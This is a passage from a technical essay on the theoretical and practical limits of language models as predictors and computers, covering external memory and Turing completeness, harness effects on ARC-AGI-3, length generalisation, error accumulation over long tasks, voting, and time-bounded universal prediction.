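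There is less evidence from language models. Merrill and Sabharwal say attempts to make padding practical have had mixed results, while Svete and colleagues cite gains on a variety of tasks. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues tested looped models on reasoning problems. These models use latent reasoning, which means they reason in internal vectors instead of written tokens. But Merrill and Sabharwal still considered it an open question whether looping is more efficient than chain of thought in practice.

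Looping also doesn't extend the window, however often the model repeats its layers.

### Updating weights while reading

Some networks adjust part of their weights during use, so they can retain information after it leaves the window. DeltaNet, for example, updates a weight matrix S by exactly one step of gradient descent on the error ½|Sk − v|², with step size β. Grazzi and colleagues classify both DeltaNet and TTT-Linear, which trains a small linear model as it reads, as linear recurrent networks.

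Such updates don't remove the finite-state bound. The changing weights and anything else the training rule stores are part of the network's state, and a fixed number of weights at fixed precision has finitely many settings. This holds for any update rule. To remove the bound, the network would have to add weights or digits of precision without limit as the sequence grows.

The number of states can be very large, however. If GPT-3 updated all 175 billion of its 16-bit weights, they would hold 2.8 trillion bits, while its window of 2,048 tokens holds about 32,000. For a coin of unknown bias, exact counts of heads and tails, at about 20 bits each, are enough for a million flips. Keeping these counts avoids the constant excess loss of a predictor that sees only the last k flips.

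Ordinary weights may not store such counts well. A running average moves by about 1/n after n coin flips, but the 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2 per cent of the number. If the network stored its estimate of a fair coin's bias in that format and rounded to the nearest value, the estimate would stop changing after a few hundred flips.

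## Is a single deployed model with external memory a universal computer?

A network that keeps its memory in its own activations or weights has finitely many states, however it updates them. But the memory can also be stored outside the network, in a file or database that grows while the model stays the same. A Turing machine has the same structure, with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. Whether a language model can serve as the table depends on which tokens the surrounding software gives it at each step.

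### One system or a family of systems

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a deployed model as a triple (T, D, C). T is the transformer, with fixed weights, fixed precision and a window of N tokens. D is the decoding rule, which picks a token from T's probabilities, for example the most probable one. C is the context manager, which stores a string r of any length and decides which tokens enter the window. At the start, r is the input. Each step then has three parts:

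$$w = C_w(r),\qquad \hat{x} = D(T(w)),\qquad r_{\text{new}} = C_r(\hat{x}, r).$$

The manager fills the window w, the model writes the token x̂, and the manager updates its string. Only r can grow.

Proving that such systems are Turing-complete requires finding, for every computable function, a single triple that computes it on inputs of every length. A scaling family needs only a suitable transformer for each length. Cui and colleagues compare scaling families to circuits. If a Turing machine solves a problem in t(n) steps, then for each n some circuit with about t(n)² gates solves it on inputs of length n. But a single circuit is not a universal computer, because it accepts inputs of only one length.

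By this standard, most proofs that transformers are Turing-complete concern scaling families. This includes Li and Wang's theorem about constant-size transformers, because the window grows with the memory the computation needs. Yet their transformer treats the window as a queue and uses only its oldest and newest tokens. A context manager could keep the rest of the queue in outside storage and pass just those two tokens to the model. One fixed transformer with a two-token window would then work for every queue length, provided the queue was long enough at the start. The theorem can therefore describe either a family or a fixed system, depending on whether the queue counts as part of the model.

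### When one transformer reads everything

A single transformer could instead read the whole history, however long it gets, without a context manager. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that this fails at any fixed precision, even if the model can write a chain of thought of any length. Their theorem covers every task in which repeating one piece of the input gives a different answer each time, such as arithmetic, where 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different sums. The model fails because rounding causes its position code, which represents positions as angles, to start repeating and turns small attention weights into zero. This doesn't contradict Li and Wang, who change the window and the position code as inputs get longer.

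With unlimited precision, the problem is that a single token's influence gets diluted. The attention scores of a fixed transformer have some maximum size, so at position j no token can get a weight of more than a constant times 1/j. Changing one early token therefore changes the first layer's output at a later position j by at most about 1/j. A second layer can average these changes over all n positions, which gives

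$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac1j \approx \frac{\ln n}{n},$$

and each further layer adds another factor of ln n. In a model with L layers, changing one token other than the last changes the final output by at most a constant times

$$\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}.$$

Qiao and colleagues also construct transformers that reach this bound, up to a constant factor.

For two layers and a million tokens, the formula gives about 0.000014. For 96 layers, as in GPT-3, its value grows until n is about 10⁴¹ and doesn't fall below 1 until n exceeds 10²⁶⁴. The constant can also be very large. If one token's attention score is 20 higher than all the others, softmax gives that token half of the weight among 485 million tokens. Qiao and colleagues suggest that dilution makes real models less confident on long inputs, but for deep models the bound is far too weak to support this.

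The bound does matter for long enough inputs. Suppose the chosen token's score must always exceed the runner-up's by some fixed margin. Then, if a sum is long enough, changing one digit doesn't change what the model writes. It does change the correct answer, so the model gets at least one of the two sums wrong.

A model that takes the highest-scoring token needs no margin. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove that training has zero probability of producing a transformer that does arithmetic correctly at every length. They assume that the trained weights follow a smooth distribution over the real numbers, and that the number of acceptable chains of thought for an input of length n grows more slowly than roughly √n. Weights stored in 16 bits don't meet the first assumption exactly. A smooth distribution also gives every particular setting of the weights a probability of zero, so the theorem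 doesn't rule out a suitable setting. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision can be Turing-complete without these assumptions.

### What each context manager allows

A manager can prompt the model for a summary whenever the window is nearly full, then replace the old tokens with the summary. Cui and colleagues cite commands in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI as examples. Such a manager reads the input once, from left to right, and never keeps more than N tokens of what it has read. A Turing machine can therefore simulate the whole system with a constant amount of memory, so the system can recognise only regular languages.

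The system cannot, for example, check whether an input of any length consists of a string, a separator and the same string again. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a window of 1,000 tokens holds about 15,610 bits, so at least two different 16,000-bit strings must leave the same contents in the window, and the system cannot distinguish them afterwards. The same limit applies to prediction. If a source prints a million random bits and then repeats them, the system's expected loss on the repetition is more than 984,000 bits. A program that stores the first million bits has zero loss on the repetition.

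An appending manager treats its string as a queue. At each step, it gives the model the first N tokens, adds the one token the model outputs to the end and removes the first token. The queue therefore never grows, so a Turing machine can simulate the system with memory proportional to the length of the input. That is enough memory to compare two copies of a string.

The converse also holds. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows that a queue with a window of two symbols can simulate any Turing machine that uses no more tape than its input occupies. Cui and colleagues prove that a small transformer can implement any rule that maps two symbols to one.

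In this construction, each symbol in the queue represents a tape cell, and a mark on one symbol records the head's position and the machine's state. The model reads a cell together with its right-hand neighbour and writes the first cell to the back of the queue. While writing the cell, it can transfer a mark to it from the neighbour, moving the mark one place left. It cannot transfer a mark to the right, because its window does not include a cell's left-hand neighbour when it rewrites that cell. To move right, the mark has to travel left around the whole queue. The rules use a fast mark and a slow mark, which move at different speeds like the hands of a clock, to determine where it stops.

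With n symbols in the queue, moving left takes 2n calls to the model, and moving right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For 1,000 symbols, that is 2,000 calls to move left and almost a billion to move right.

To be Turing-complete, the system needs a queue that can grow. When the head reaches the end marker, the model writes a blank cell and a new end marker instead of a single symbol, which makes the queue one cell longer. This exception is enough to make the system Turing-complete. A manager that can read and write separate storage also makes it Turing-complete, and is faster because it can go directly to the cell it needs instead of rotating the queue.

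### Testing real models case by case

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connects Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to a memory that stores values under names. The system simulates $U_{15,2}$, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. For each state, the memory holds a prompt with that state's rule. A short program fetches the current prompt, inserts the symbol under the head, sends the result to the model and carries out the instructions in the reply. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, the reply has to contain instructions to write a 0, add 1 to the head's position and select the prompt for state B.

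Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29. Schuurmans tested all 29 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, and every reply was correct. Each step of any computation is one of these cases, so by induction the system can carry out computations of any length. But he calls the model's behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get reliable replies to prompts with an "else" branch.

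In the 2024 paper, Schuurmans and colleagues do without the separate memory and the program that interprets replies. Translating $U_{15,2}$ into rules for a queue gives 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 of the rules write two symbols. They put all the rules into one prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 and checked, again at temperature zero, that the model gave the right output for each of the 2,027 pairs of symbols.

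Both proofs assume that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. With 1,000 symbols in the queue, even one random error per billion calls would probably corrupt a single move to the right.

Qiao and colleagues prove a more general result about agents, which are systems that call a model repeatedly and save its results in a memory. For every Turing machine, they construct an agent with two transformers of fixed size and precision. One checks whether the machine has halted, and the other computes its next step. The agent uses simple tools, which are the same for every machine, to pass text between the memory and the transformers. A computation of t steps takes at most t + 1 rounds.

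They also had three language models evaluate 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. The models either answered in a single reply or worked as agents that did one operation at a time and saved the result. With 30 operations, the agents' accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher. On short expressions the agents were sometimes worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. As an agent, GLM4.5-air made 126 mathematical errors instead of 341, but it failed to finish or to follow the required format 90 times instead of 11. Because an expression with 30 operations fits easily into these models' context windows, the agents' advantage came from dividing up the work, not from the unlimited memory in the theorem.

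### Does the memory supply the universality?

The unlimited part of all these systems is the memory, and with some context managers the model contributes nothing important. Cui and colleagues point out that if the manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete with any transformer. To rule this out, they limit their managers to a few fixed operations on a queue. Schuurmans similarly limits the program around Flan-U-PaLM to text processing that a finite-state machine could do. The model is necessary in these restricted systems because a queue without a model to rewrite its symbols only moves them from the front to the back.

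The language model is also easy to replace. Schuurmans and colleagues note that a 4-gram model, which can look up the next two symbols from the previous two, can simulate any Turing machine in the same way. In their experiment, Gemini acts as a lookup table with 2,027 entries, all of which are already in its prompt. The result is still valid, since the table of a universal Turing machine can be even smaller. But universality in this sense requires so little that it is weak evidence of how capable a model is.

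With unlimited external storage and a suitable program, a fixed model can run any computable prediction method. It could keep exact counts for a coin of unknown bias, or continue the Champernowne sequence after its numbers become too long for the context window. The finite-state bound on prediction therefore no longer applies. However, someone or something has to supply the program, and the resulting predictor is still computable, so it can't be universal for all computable sources.

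### The same model in two harnesses

Context management can also make a large difference on tasks of limited length. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software around a model). The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

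ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, achieved at different reasoning settings. At the maximum reasoning setting, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, and the Provider Adapter run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

The scores don't show that either system is Turing-complete, or that the higher-scoring one can solve a larger class of problems. A benchmark tests a limited number of games, and a finite-state machine with enough states could play them all. Compaction is a form of summarising, which is the weakest context manager that Cui and colleagues analyse. On games of this length, which information the system keeps evidently matters more than whether its memory could grow without limit. The comparison also can't separate the effect of compaction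 from that of preserved reasoning, because the Provider Adapter uses both.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness for Astra's score of 99.9 per cent, but an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored much lower with similar context management. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI ran it with preserved reasoning and compaction. If the two set-ups are comparable, the harness alone cannot account for Astra's score, which is about 60 points higher.

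## Do trained models carry out the long computations they can express?

The proofs that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine use hand-picked weights. Training has to find suitable weights from examples, and the trained model then has to apply them thousands or millions of times without a mistake.

### Learning from written-out steps

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proved that training can find a good approximation to any efficiently computable function if the examples spell out every step. Malach's predictor is much simpler than a transformer. To choose between 0 and 1 as the next token, it multiplies each earlier token by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In a single step it can't even compute the exclusive or of two bits a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It can if it first writes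 one intermediate token, c = a AND b, and then outputs 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1.

A circuit of T threshold gates can be written in the same way as a text of T tokens, one for each gate. Every function that a Turing machine computes in polynomial time has such a circuit of polynomial size, so the text also has polynomial length.

Learning is easy because the training data include the correct output of every gate. Each position has its own weights, so training splits into T separate linear classification problems that standard methods solve efficiently. To keep the chance of an error anywhere in the text below ε, the proof bounds the error rate at each step by ε/T. For a million steps and an even chance of success, that is an error rate of one in two million per step. A predictor that gets every step right when given the correct history will reproduce that history when it generates text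 itself, so its accuracy on the training texts carries over to its own output.

The theorem assumes a lot about the data, because someone must already know the computation to write it out. It also fixes the input length and the number of steps in advance, so it gives no guarantee for longer inputs. It assumes little about initialisation, because linear classification with a convex loss has no bad local minima where training could get stuck.

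Training on written intermediate steps can make a task much easier to learn. One example is finding the parity (odd or even) of an unknown subset of n bits. Malach recalls that variants of gradient descent need exponentially many training steps when given only the inputs and answers, whereas about log n intermediate tokens make the problem easy. Fewer, larger written steps are harder to learn. With 100 bits, combining two at a time takes up to 99 steps, and there are 4,950 possible pairs of input bits. Combining ten at a time reduces the maximum to 11 steps, but there are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

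Malach also taught four-digit multiplication to a network with 775 million parameters and no attention, using examples with all the working written out. The network got 96.9 per cent of a sample of held-out products exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3 per cent for GPT-4, which hadn't had this training. The experiment didn't test multiplication of longer numbers.

In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon prove that if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, stochastic gradient descent can learn it too, with a network of polynomial size. Their proof needs no written-out steps, but it relies on an architecture and initial weights designed so that the training updates carry out the other algorithm. For parity, that algorithm could be Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as an equation.

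The result fails if each update averages over all the examples or a large enough batch of them. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average gradient contains almost no information about which parity is correct. Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be no practical reason to use gradient descent in this roundabout way. They argue that a proof of what deep learning cannot learn needs further assumptions, such as an ordinary random initialisation.

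### Longer inputs than those in training

A program that generates a sequence works at any length, but in 2022 experiments by Delétang and colleagues, transformers often failed on strings longer than those in training. The experiments raised the question of when a transformer learns such a program. The most successful theory so far uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether a string contains more a's than b's.

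Huang and colleagues proved the main theorem in 2025, and Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues summarise it in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). The theorem concerns an idealised learner that picks, from a restricted class of transformers, the simplest one that fits every input up to length n. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for large enough n the chosen transformer also works on longer inputs. In experiments, transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when the task has a C-RASP program and tend to fail when it doesn't.

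Kraus and colleagues apply the theory to chain of thought. Parity has a suitable written procedure. For the input 1101, which has three ones, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd". It stops when it has written one more label than there are ones, and the last label is the answer. But they prove that, with a fixed vocabulary, every yes-or-no problem with a C-RASP chain of thought is in TC0. Although polynomially many written steps let a transformer express everything in P, the theory guarantees transfer to longer inputs only within TC0, the class that a single forward pass already reaches.

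Simulating a Turing machine requires finding the latest entry for a tape cell among all the earlier ones, which C-RASP programs cannot do in general. Kraus and colleagues avoid this by giving every cell its own "signpost" token and recording only changes of value. The model can then work out a cell's current value by counting its changes. For example, a cell that has changed twice from 0 to 1 and once from 1 to 0 now contains 1. With this format, the guarantee covers every Turing machine, and the number of written tokens is proportional to the machine's running time. However, the vocabulary must grow with the tape, so the result applies to a family of increasingly large systems rather than one fixed system.

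Transformers trained from scratch on parity, Boolean formulas and products of permutations didn't transfer to longer chains of thought, but adding signposts and recorded changes improved the results. The same additions also helped when Kraus and colleagues used them in prompts for existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

For C-RASP programs, the required length of the training examples grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no algorithm can decide whether two C-RASP programs accept the same strings. If we could compute, for each program size, a length by which any two programs that accept different sets of strings must disagree on some string, we could decide this by testing every string up to that length.

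For transformers with a fixed number of bits per number, the same paper proves an exponential bound and shows that it is tight. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) finds that the number of training examples must also be exponential in the size of the smallest program. The class of fixed-precision transformers is smaller and excludes even the majority function, because constant precision keeps a transformer within AC0. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether a natural class between this one and the larger one has manageable bounds.

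M compares well with this, since on a deterministic source its number of errors is roughly proportional to the length of the source's program. But its guarantee covers only the sequence that actually occurs, whereas these theorems require the right answer on every possible string, including rare ones that would add almost nothing to the average loss.

### How errors accumulate

If each step is independently correct with probability p, then t steps are all correct with probability $p^t$. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s is therefore

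$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If a model is 99 per cent accurate per step, its chance of getting every step right falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, this takes 693 steps. To have an even chance of completing a million steps correctly, the model needs an error rate of about 7 in 10 million per step.

Suppose a predictor has the right program for a deterministic sequence but needs 1,000 steps to compute the next bit. If each step is 99.9 per cent accurate and any error turns the answer into a coin flip, the predictor gets through all the steps correctly only about 37 per cent of the time, and its answer is right about 68 per cent of the time. If it gives that answer a probability of 0.68, its average loss is 0.90 bits, only slightly better than the 1 bit it would lose by guessing.

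Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether language models behave like this formula. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common words integers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

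The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models did worse as the share of errors in the history increased, and larger models were no less affected.

This is reasonable behaviour for a sequence predictor. A text with ten wrong sums probably contains an eleventh, and a predictor that minimises log loss should allow for that. It becomes a problem when we use the same predictions to carry out a computation. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewarded these models for correct answers rather than likely continuations. The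 models also lost their earlier reasoning between turns, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and measured how many it could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error in 10,000 steps. An even chance of completing a million steps without error would require a rate about 150 times lower. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how far a current model such as GPT-6 Astra would get. The task also isn't inherently sequential, since TC0 circuits can add up a list of integers, so the models' failures without written reasoning don't follow from the theorems about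 depth.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also find that constant independent errors fit badly. They propose that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors add up over the context until they push the output past a threshold and produce a wrong token. If the errors can point in q directions and their typical size grows in proportion to the length c of the task, a formula with two fitted parameters, q and a noise rate r, gives the accuracy. For q = 2 it simplifies to

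$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

The table compares this curve with independent errors when both give an accuracy of 50 per cent at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating noise (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Accumulating noise barely affects accuracy on short tasks, then makes it fall abruptly as tasks get longer. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks. It fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed a method, the formula fitted again. A good fit doesn't establish the mechanism, however, because a version in which the noise grows with the square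 root of the length fitted about as well, though its values of q were harder to interpret.

Their remedy resembles the signposts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to label each digit with a power of x, as in a polynomial, multiplied long numbers more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### Puzzles with the algorithm supplied

Some researchers have taken failures on long tasks as evidence that models cannot reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. On all four puzzles, the accuracy of models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet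 fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which its human co-author says Claude Opus largely wrote, attributes the failures to the design of the tests. Some of the puzzles had no solution. In one, pairs of people had to cross a river under restrictions on who could be together, which is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. This is correct, but it doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi. The comment also argues that the models ran into limits on the length of their output. That is unconvincing for seven disks, around where the failures began, because the solution has 127 moves and a budget of 64,000 tokens allows about 500 tokens per move.

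The way the results are plotted makes the collapse look more sudden than it is. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success if errors are independent. A model that solves 90 per cent of puzzles at one size would then solve 81 per cent with one more disk, and 66, 43, 19 and 3 per cent as further disks are added one at a time.

Raju and Netrapalli repeated the test with ten disks, asking for only the first c moves. They labelled the disks in random order so that the model couldn't recite a memorised solution, and supplied a rule that uses the binary digits of the move number to determine which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following their curve. Since the rule was in the prompt, they attribute the collapse to accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning. Dividing up the work isn't always enough, since *Rethinking the Illusion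 of Thinking* (2025) reports that a model asked for a few moves at a time still failed early on the larger puzzles.

### Correcting errors by voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length. Each call covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

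If each reply is independently right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

If p is 0.999, taking a single reply per move would solve the whole puzzle about once in $10^{456}$ attempts. With a lead of two votes, the chance of success is about 35 per cent, and with three it is about 99.9 per cent. The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but no fixed lead is enough for an unlimited computation. With a lead of three, the chance of success falls to one half after about 690 million steps, and each vote added to the lead multiplies that number by about a thousand.

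Voting on each step works because it corrects errors before the next step builds on them. Voting on complete solutions works only if several of them are entirely correct. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over complete solutions barely increased the number of words a model could add up.

The formula also assumes independent errors. In an early test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But in the full run, some moves were much harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted replies were often wrong, so the system discarded them, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Voting lowers accuracy if the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. With p = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct move from 40 to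 23 per cent.

The model relied heavily on the surrounding software, which divided up the task and passed the position of the disks from one call to the next. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy so that they could study execution alone. In the arithmetic experiments of Qiao and colleagues, the model also had to choose which operation to do next. Working step by step with a memory helped most on long expressions. Wrong choices caused almost half of GLM4.5-air's mathematical errors as an agent (60, compared with 66 mistakes in calculation).

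## How close to universal can a predictor with limited time be?

Even a model that carried out every step without error would have to finish each prediction within some time limit, and whatever the limit, there are computable sequences it could not predict. How close it can come to universal depends on how complicated those sequences are and how much a predictor gains from extra time.

### A sequence that defeats a given transformer

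The trick of always printing the symbol to which a predictor assigns lower probability goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes the conflict Putnam exposed between requiring a universal predictor to be computable and requiring it to be able to learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg argues that a generalised form of Putnam's argument also defeats Solomonoff's attempt at a universal method, and that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others.

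The argument applies directly to a transformer with fixed weights that reads the last k tokens. A program can run the transformer on those tokens, print the next token it rates least likely, and repeat. Each printed token takes one forward pass and a search for the lowest probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the lowest probability is at most 1/50,000, so the transformer loses at least 15.6 bits on every token, however long the sequence runs, and does no better than a uniform random guess.

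The program consists of the weights and a fixed amount of code. GPT-3's weights take 2.8 trillion bits, so M's total loss on the sequence is at most about that much. GPT-3's loss exceeds this bound after about 180 billion tokens and keeps growing.

The next token depends only on the window, and there are finitely many windows, so some window must recur, and the sequence repeats from then on. For example, if a predictor always gives the latest symbol a 90 per cent chance of occurring again, the sequence that defeats it is 010101…, which a much simpler predictor could continue. For large windows, the repetition comes too late to be useful. With a window of 1,000 binary symbols, and choices as irregular as random ones, the first repeat would come after roughly $2^{500}$, or $10^{150}$, symbols. Until then, the obvious way to predict the sequence is to run the same transformer and pick the token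 to which it assigns the lowest probability.

Natural sources are unlikely to produce such a sequence. But computing it takes only slightly more resources than running the predictor that fails on it, so a slightly larger budget always makes it possible to predict some sequence that was out of range before.

### Strong predictors are complicated

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, used the same construction to work out how complex a good predictor has to be. His predictors output a single next symbol, and they count as learning a sequence if they make only finitely many errors on it. There is no limit on the time or data they can use.

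A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence is a million random bits followed by zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right on every bit after the first million. But every predictor fails to learn some sequence that is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Randomising the predictions doesn't help, because a program can simulate the predictor enough times to estimate which symbol it is less likely to choose, then output that symbol.

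Legg also shows that about n bits are enough. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print infinite sequences. The predictor has h built in, and storing it takes roughly n bits. To predict the next symbol, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed a symbol at that position, then follows one that agrees with the data. After enough data, only the right sequence still agrees. Without h, the predictor couldn't tell whether to keep waiting for a program that has stopped printing, and it couldn't learn h from any amount of observed data.

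Beyond some level of complexity, mathematicians can't prove that such a predictor works. Suppose a sound formal system could prove, for some large n, that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found this one and print the predictor. The search program needs only about log n bits to specify n, yet it would print a predictor whose complexity is at least about n, which is impossible when n is large.

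By Legg's theorem, the size of GPT-3's weights means it could learn every sequence only up to a complexity of at most about 2.8 trillion bits. The true limit is far lower, because a model with a fixed context window can't keep predicting the Champernowne sequence correctly forever, and a program of a few lines can print that sequence.

The theorem also holds for complexity measures that count the time needed per symbol, because reversing a prediction takes almost no time. This version matters for a predictor that has a short description but runs slowly.

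### Every short program, with a time limit

M becomes computable if we average the predictions of only the programs of at most l bits and allow each of them t steps per symbol. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ such programs, so each can have a weight of $2^{-(l+1)}$. If one of them prints the sequence in time, the mixture's total loss is at most l + 1 bits, however long the sequence is. A predictor that follows the weighted majority makes at most l + 1 errors, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the programs compute probabilities instead of printing symbols, the mixture can also predict random sources, with a regret of at most l + 1 bits.

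Predicting each symbol takes close to $2^{l+1} \times t$ steps. The table is for t = 1,000 and a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second, about the speed of today's largest supercomputers.

| Longest program (bits) | Regret at most (bits) | Steps per symbol | Time per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 nanoseconds |
| 40 | 41 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 milliseconds |
| 60 | 61 | 2 × 10²¹ | 38 minutes |
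| 80 | 81 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 77 years |
| 100 | 101 | 3 × 10³³ | 80 million years |

GPT-3's 350 billion operations per token would let the mixture include programs of up to 27 bits, the length of three to four characters of text. Doubling the number of operations would add one more bit. The mixture therefore uses computation inefficiently, even though its guarantee has the same form as M's.

*From SLT to AIT* derives an error bound similar to Solomonoff's, but weaker, for a bounded, computable form of induction over programs, as a step towards describing how neural networks learn. It also finds that the bounded version keeps some of M's independence from the choice of universal machine.

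The mixture has a short program, which needs only the numbers l and t and a loop over all programs. By Putnam's argument, there is a sequence with an equally short program that the mixture predicts badly. If l is a few thousand bits, the sequence's program may well be short enough to be in the mixture, but it takes about $2^{l+1} \times t$ steps to print each symbol and so exceeds the time limit. A transformer, by contrast, takes trillions of bits to describe but computes each prediction quickly.

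### Keeping the search polynomial

Trying every program up to a given length takes polynomial time if that length grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Vladimir Vovk built a predictor for this case in 1989, which Filan and colleagues describe. Vovk counts a source as simple if a machine can compute the probability of any string of n symbols within γ(n) steps while reading at most α(n) bits of some program. The program may be infinitely long, so the machine can use more of it as the data grow. Vovk proved that if α is logarithmic, γ is polynomial and both are easy to compute, a single polynomial-time predictor works for every source that is simple under these limits.

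The logarithm matters because there are $2^{\alpha(n)}$ ways to begin a program, which is only $n^c$ when $\alpha(n) = c\log_2 n$. With c = 2, a predictor that has seen 1,000 symbols can consider all of the roughly one million 20-bit beginnings. After a million symbols, it can consider all of the roughly one trillion 40-bit beginnings. A source that needs 200 bits from the start qualifies only if α(n) includes a constant of about 200. An exhaustive search then takes $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, times as long, which is impractical even though the running time is still polynomial in n.

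Filan and colleagues object that the user has to fix α and γ in advance. If γ(n) is n², there are sources computable in n³ steps that the predictor can't learn, and the same is true of any other polynomial. (Speed priors avoid this choice, but no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the ones that Filan and colleagues analyse.)

### A generator with a secret key

These methods all search through programs. If secure cryptography is possible, no efficient algorithm can skip this search and go directly to the right program for every efficient source.

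Suppose a source draws a random 256-bit key and uses a cryptographic generator to stretch it into a million bits. M's total loss is at most about 256 bits plus a constant for the generator's program, because the key and the generator together are a short program for the whole sequence. A bounded mixture does equally well if its limits include that program, but it has to run at least $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) programs.

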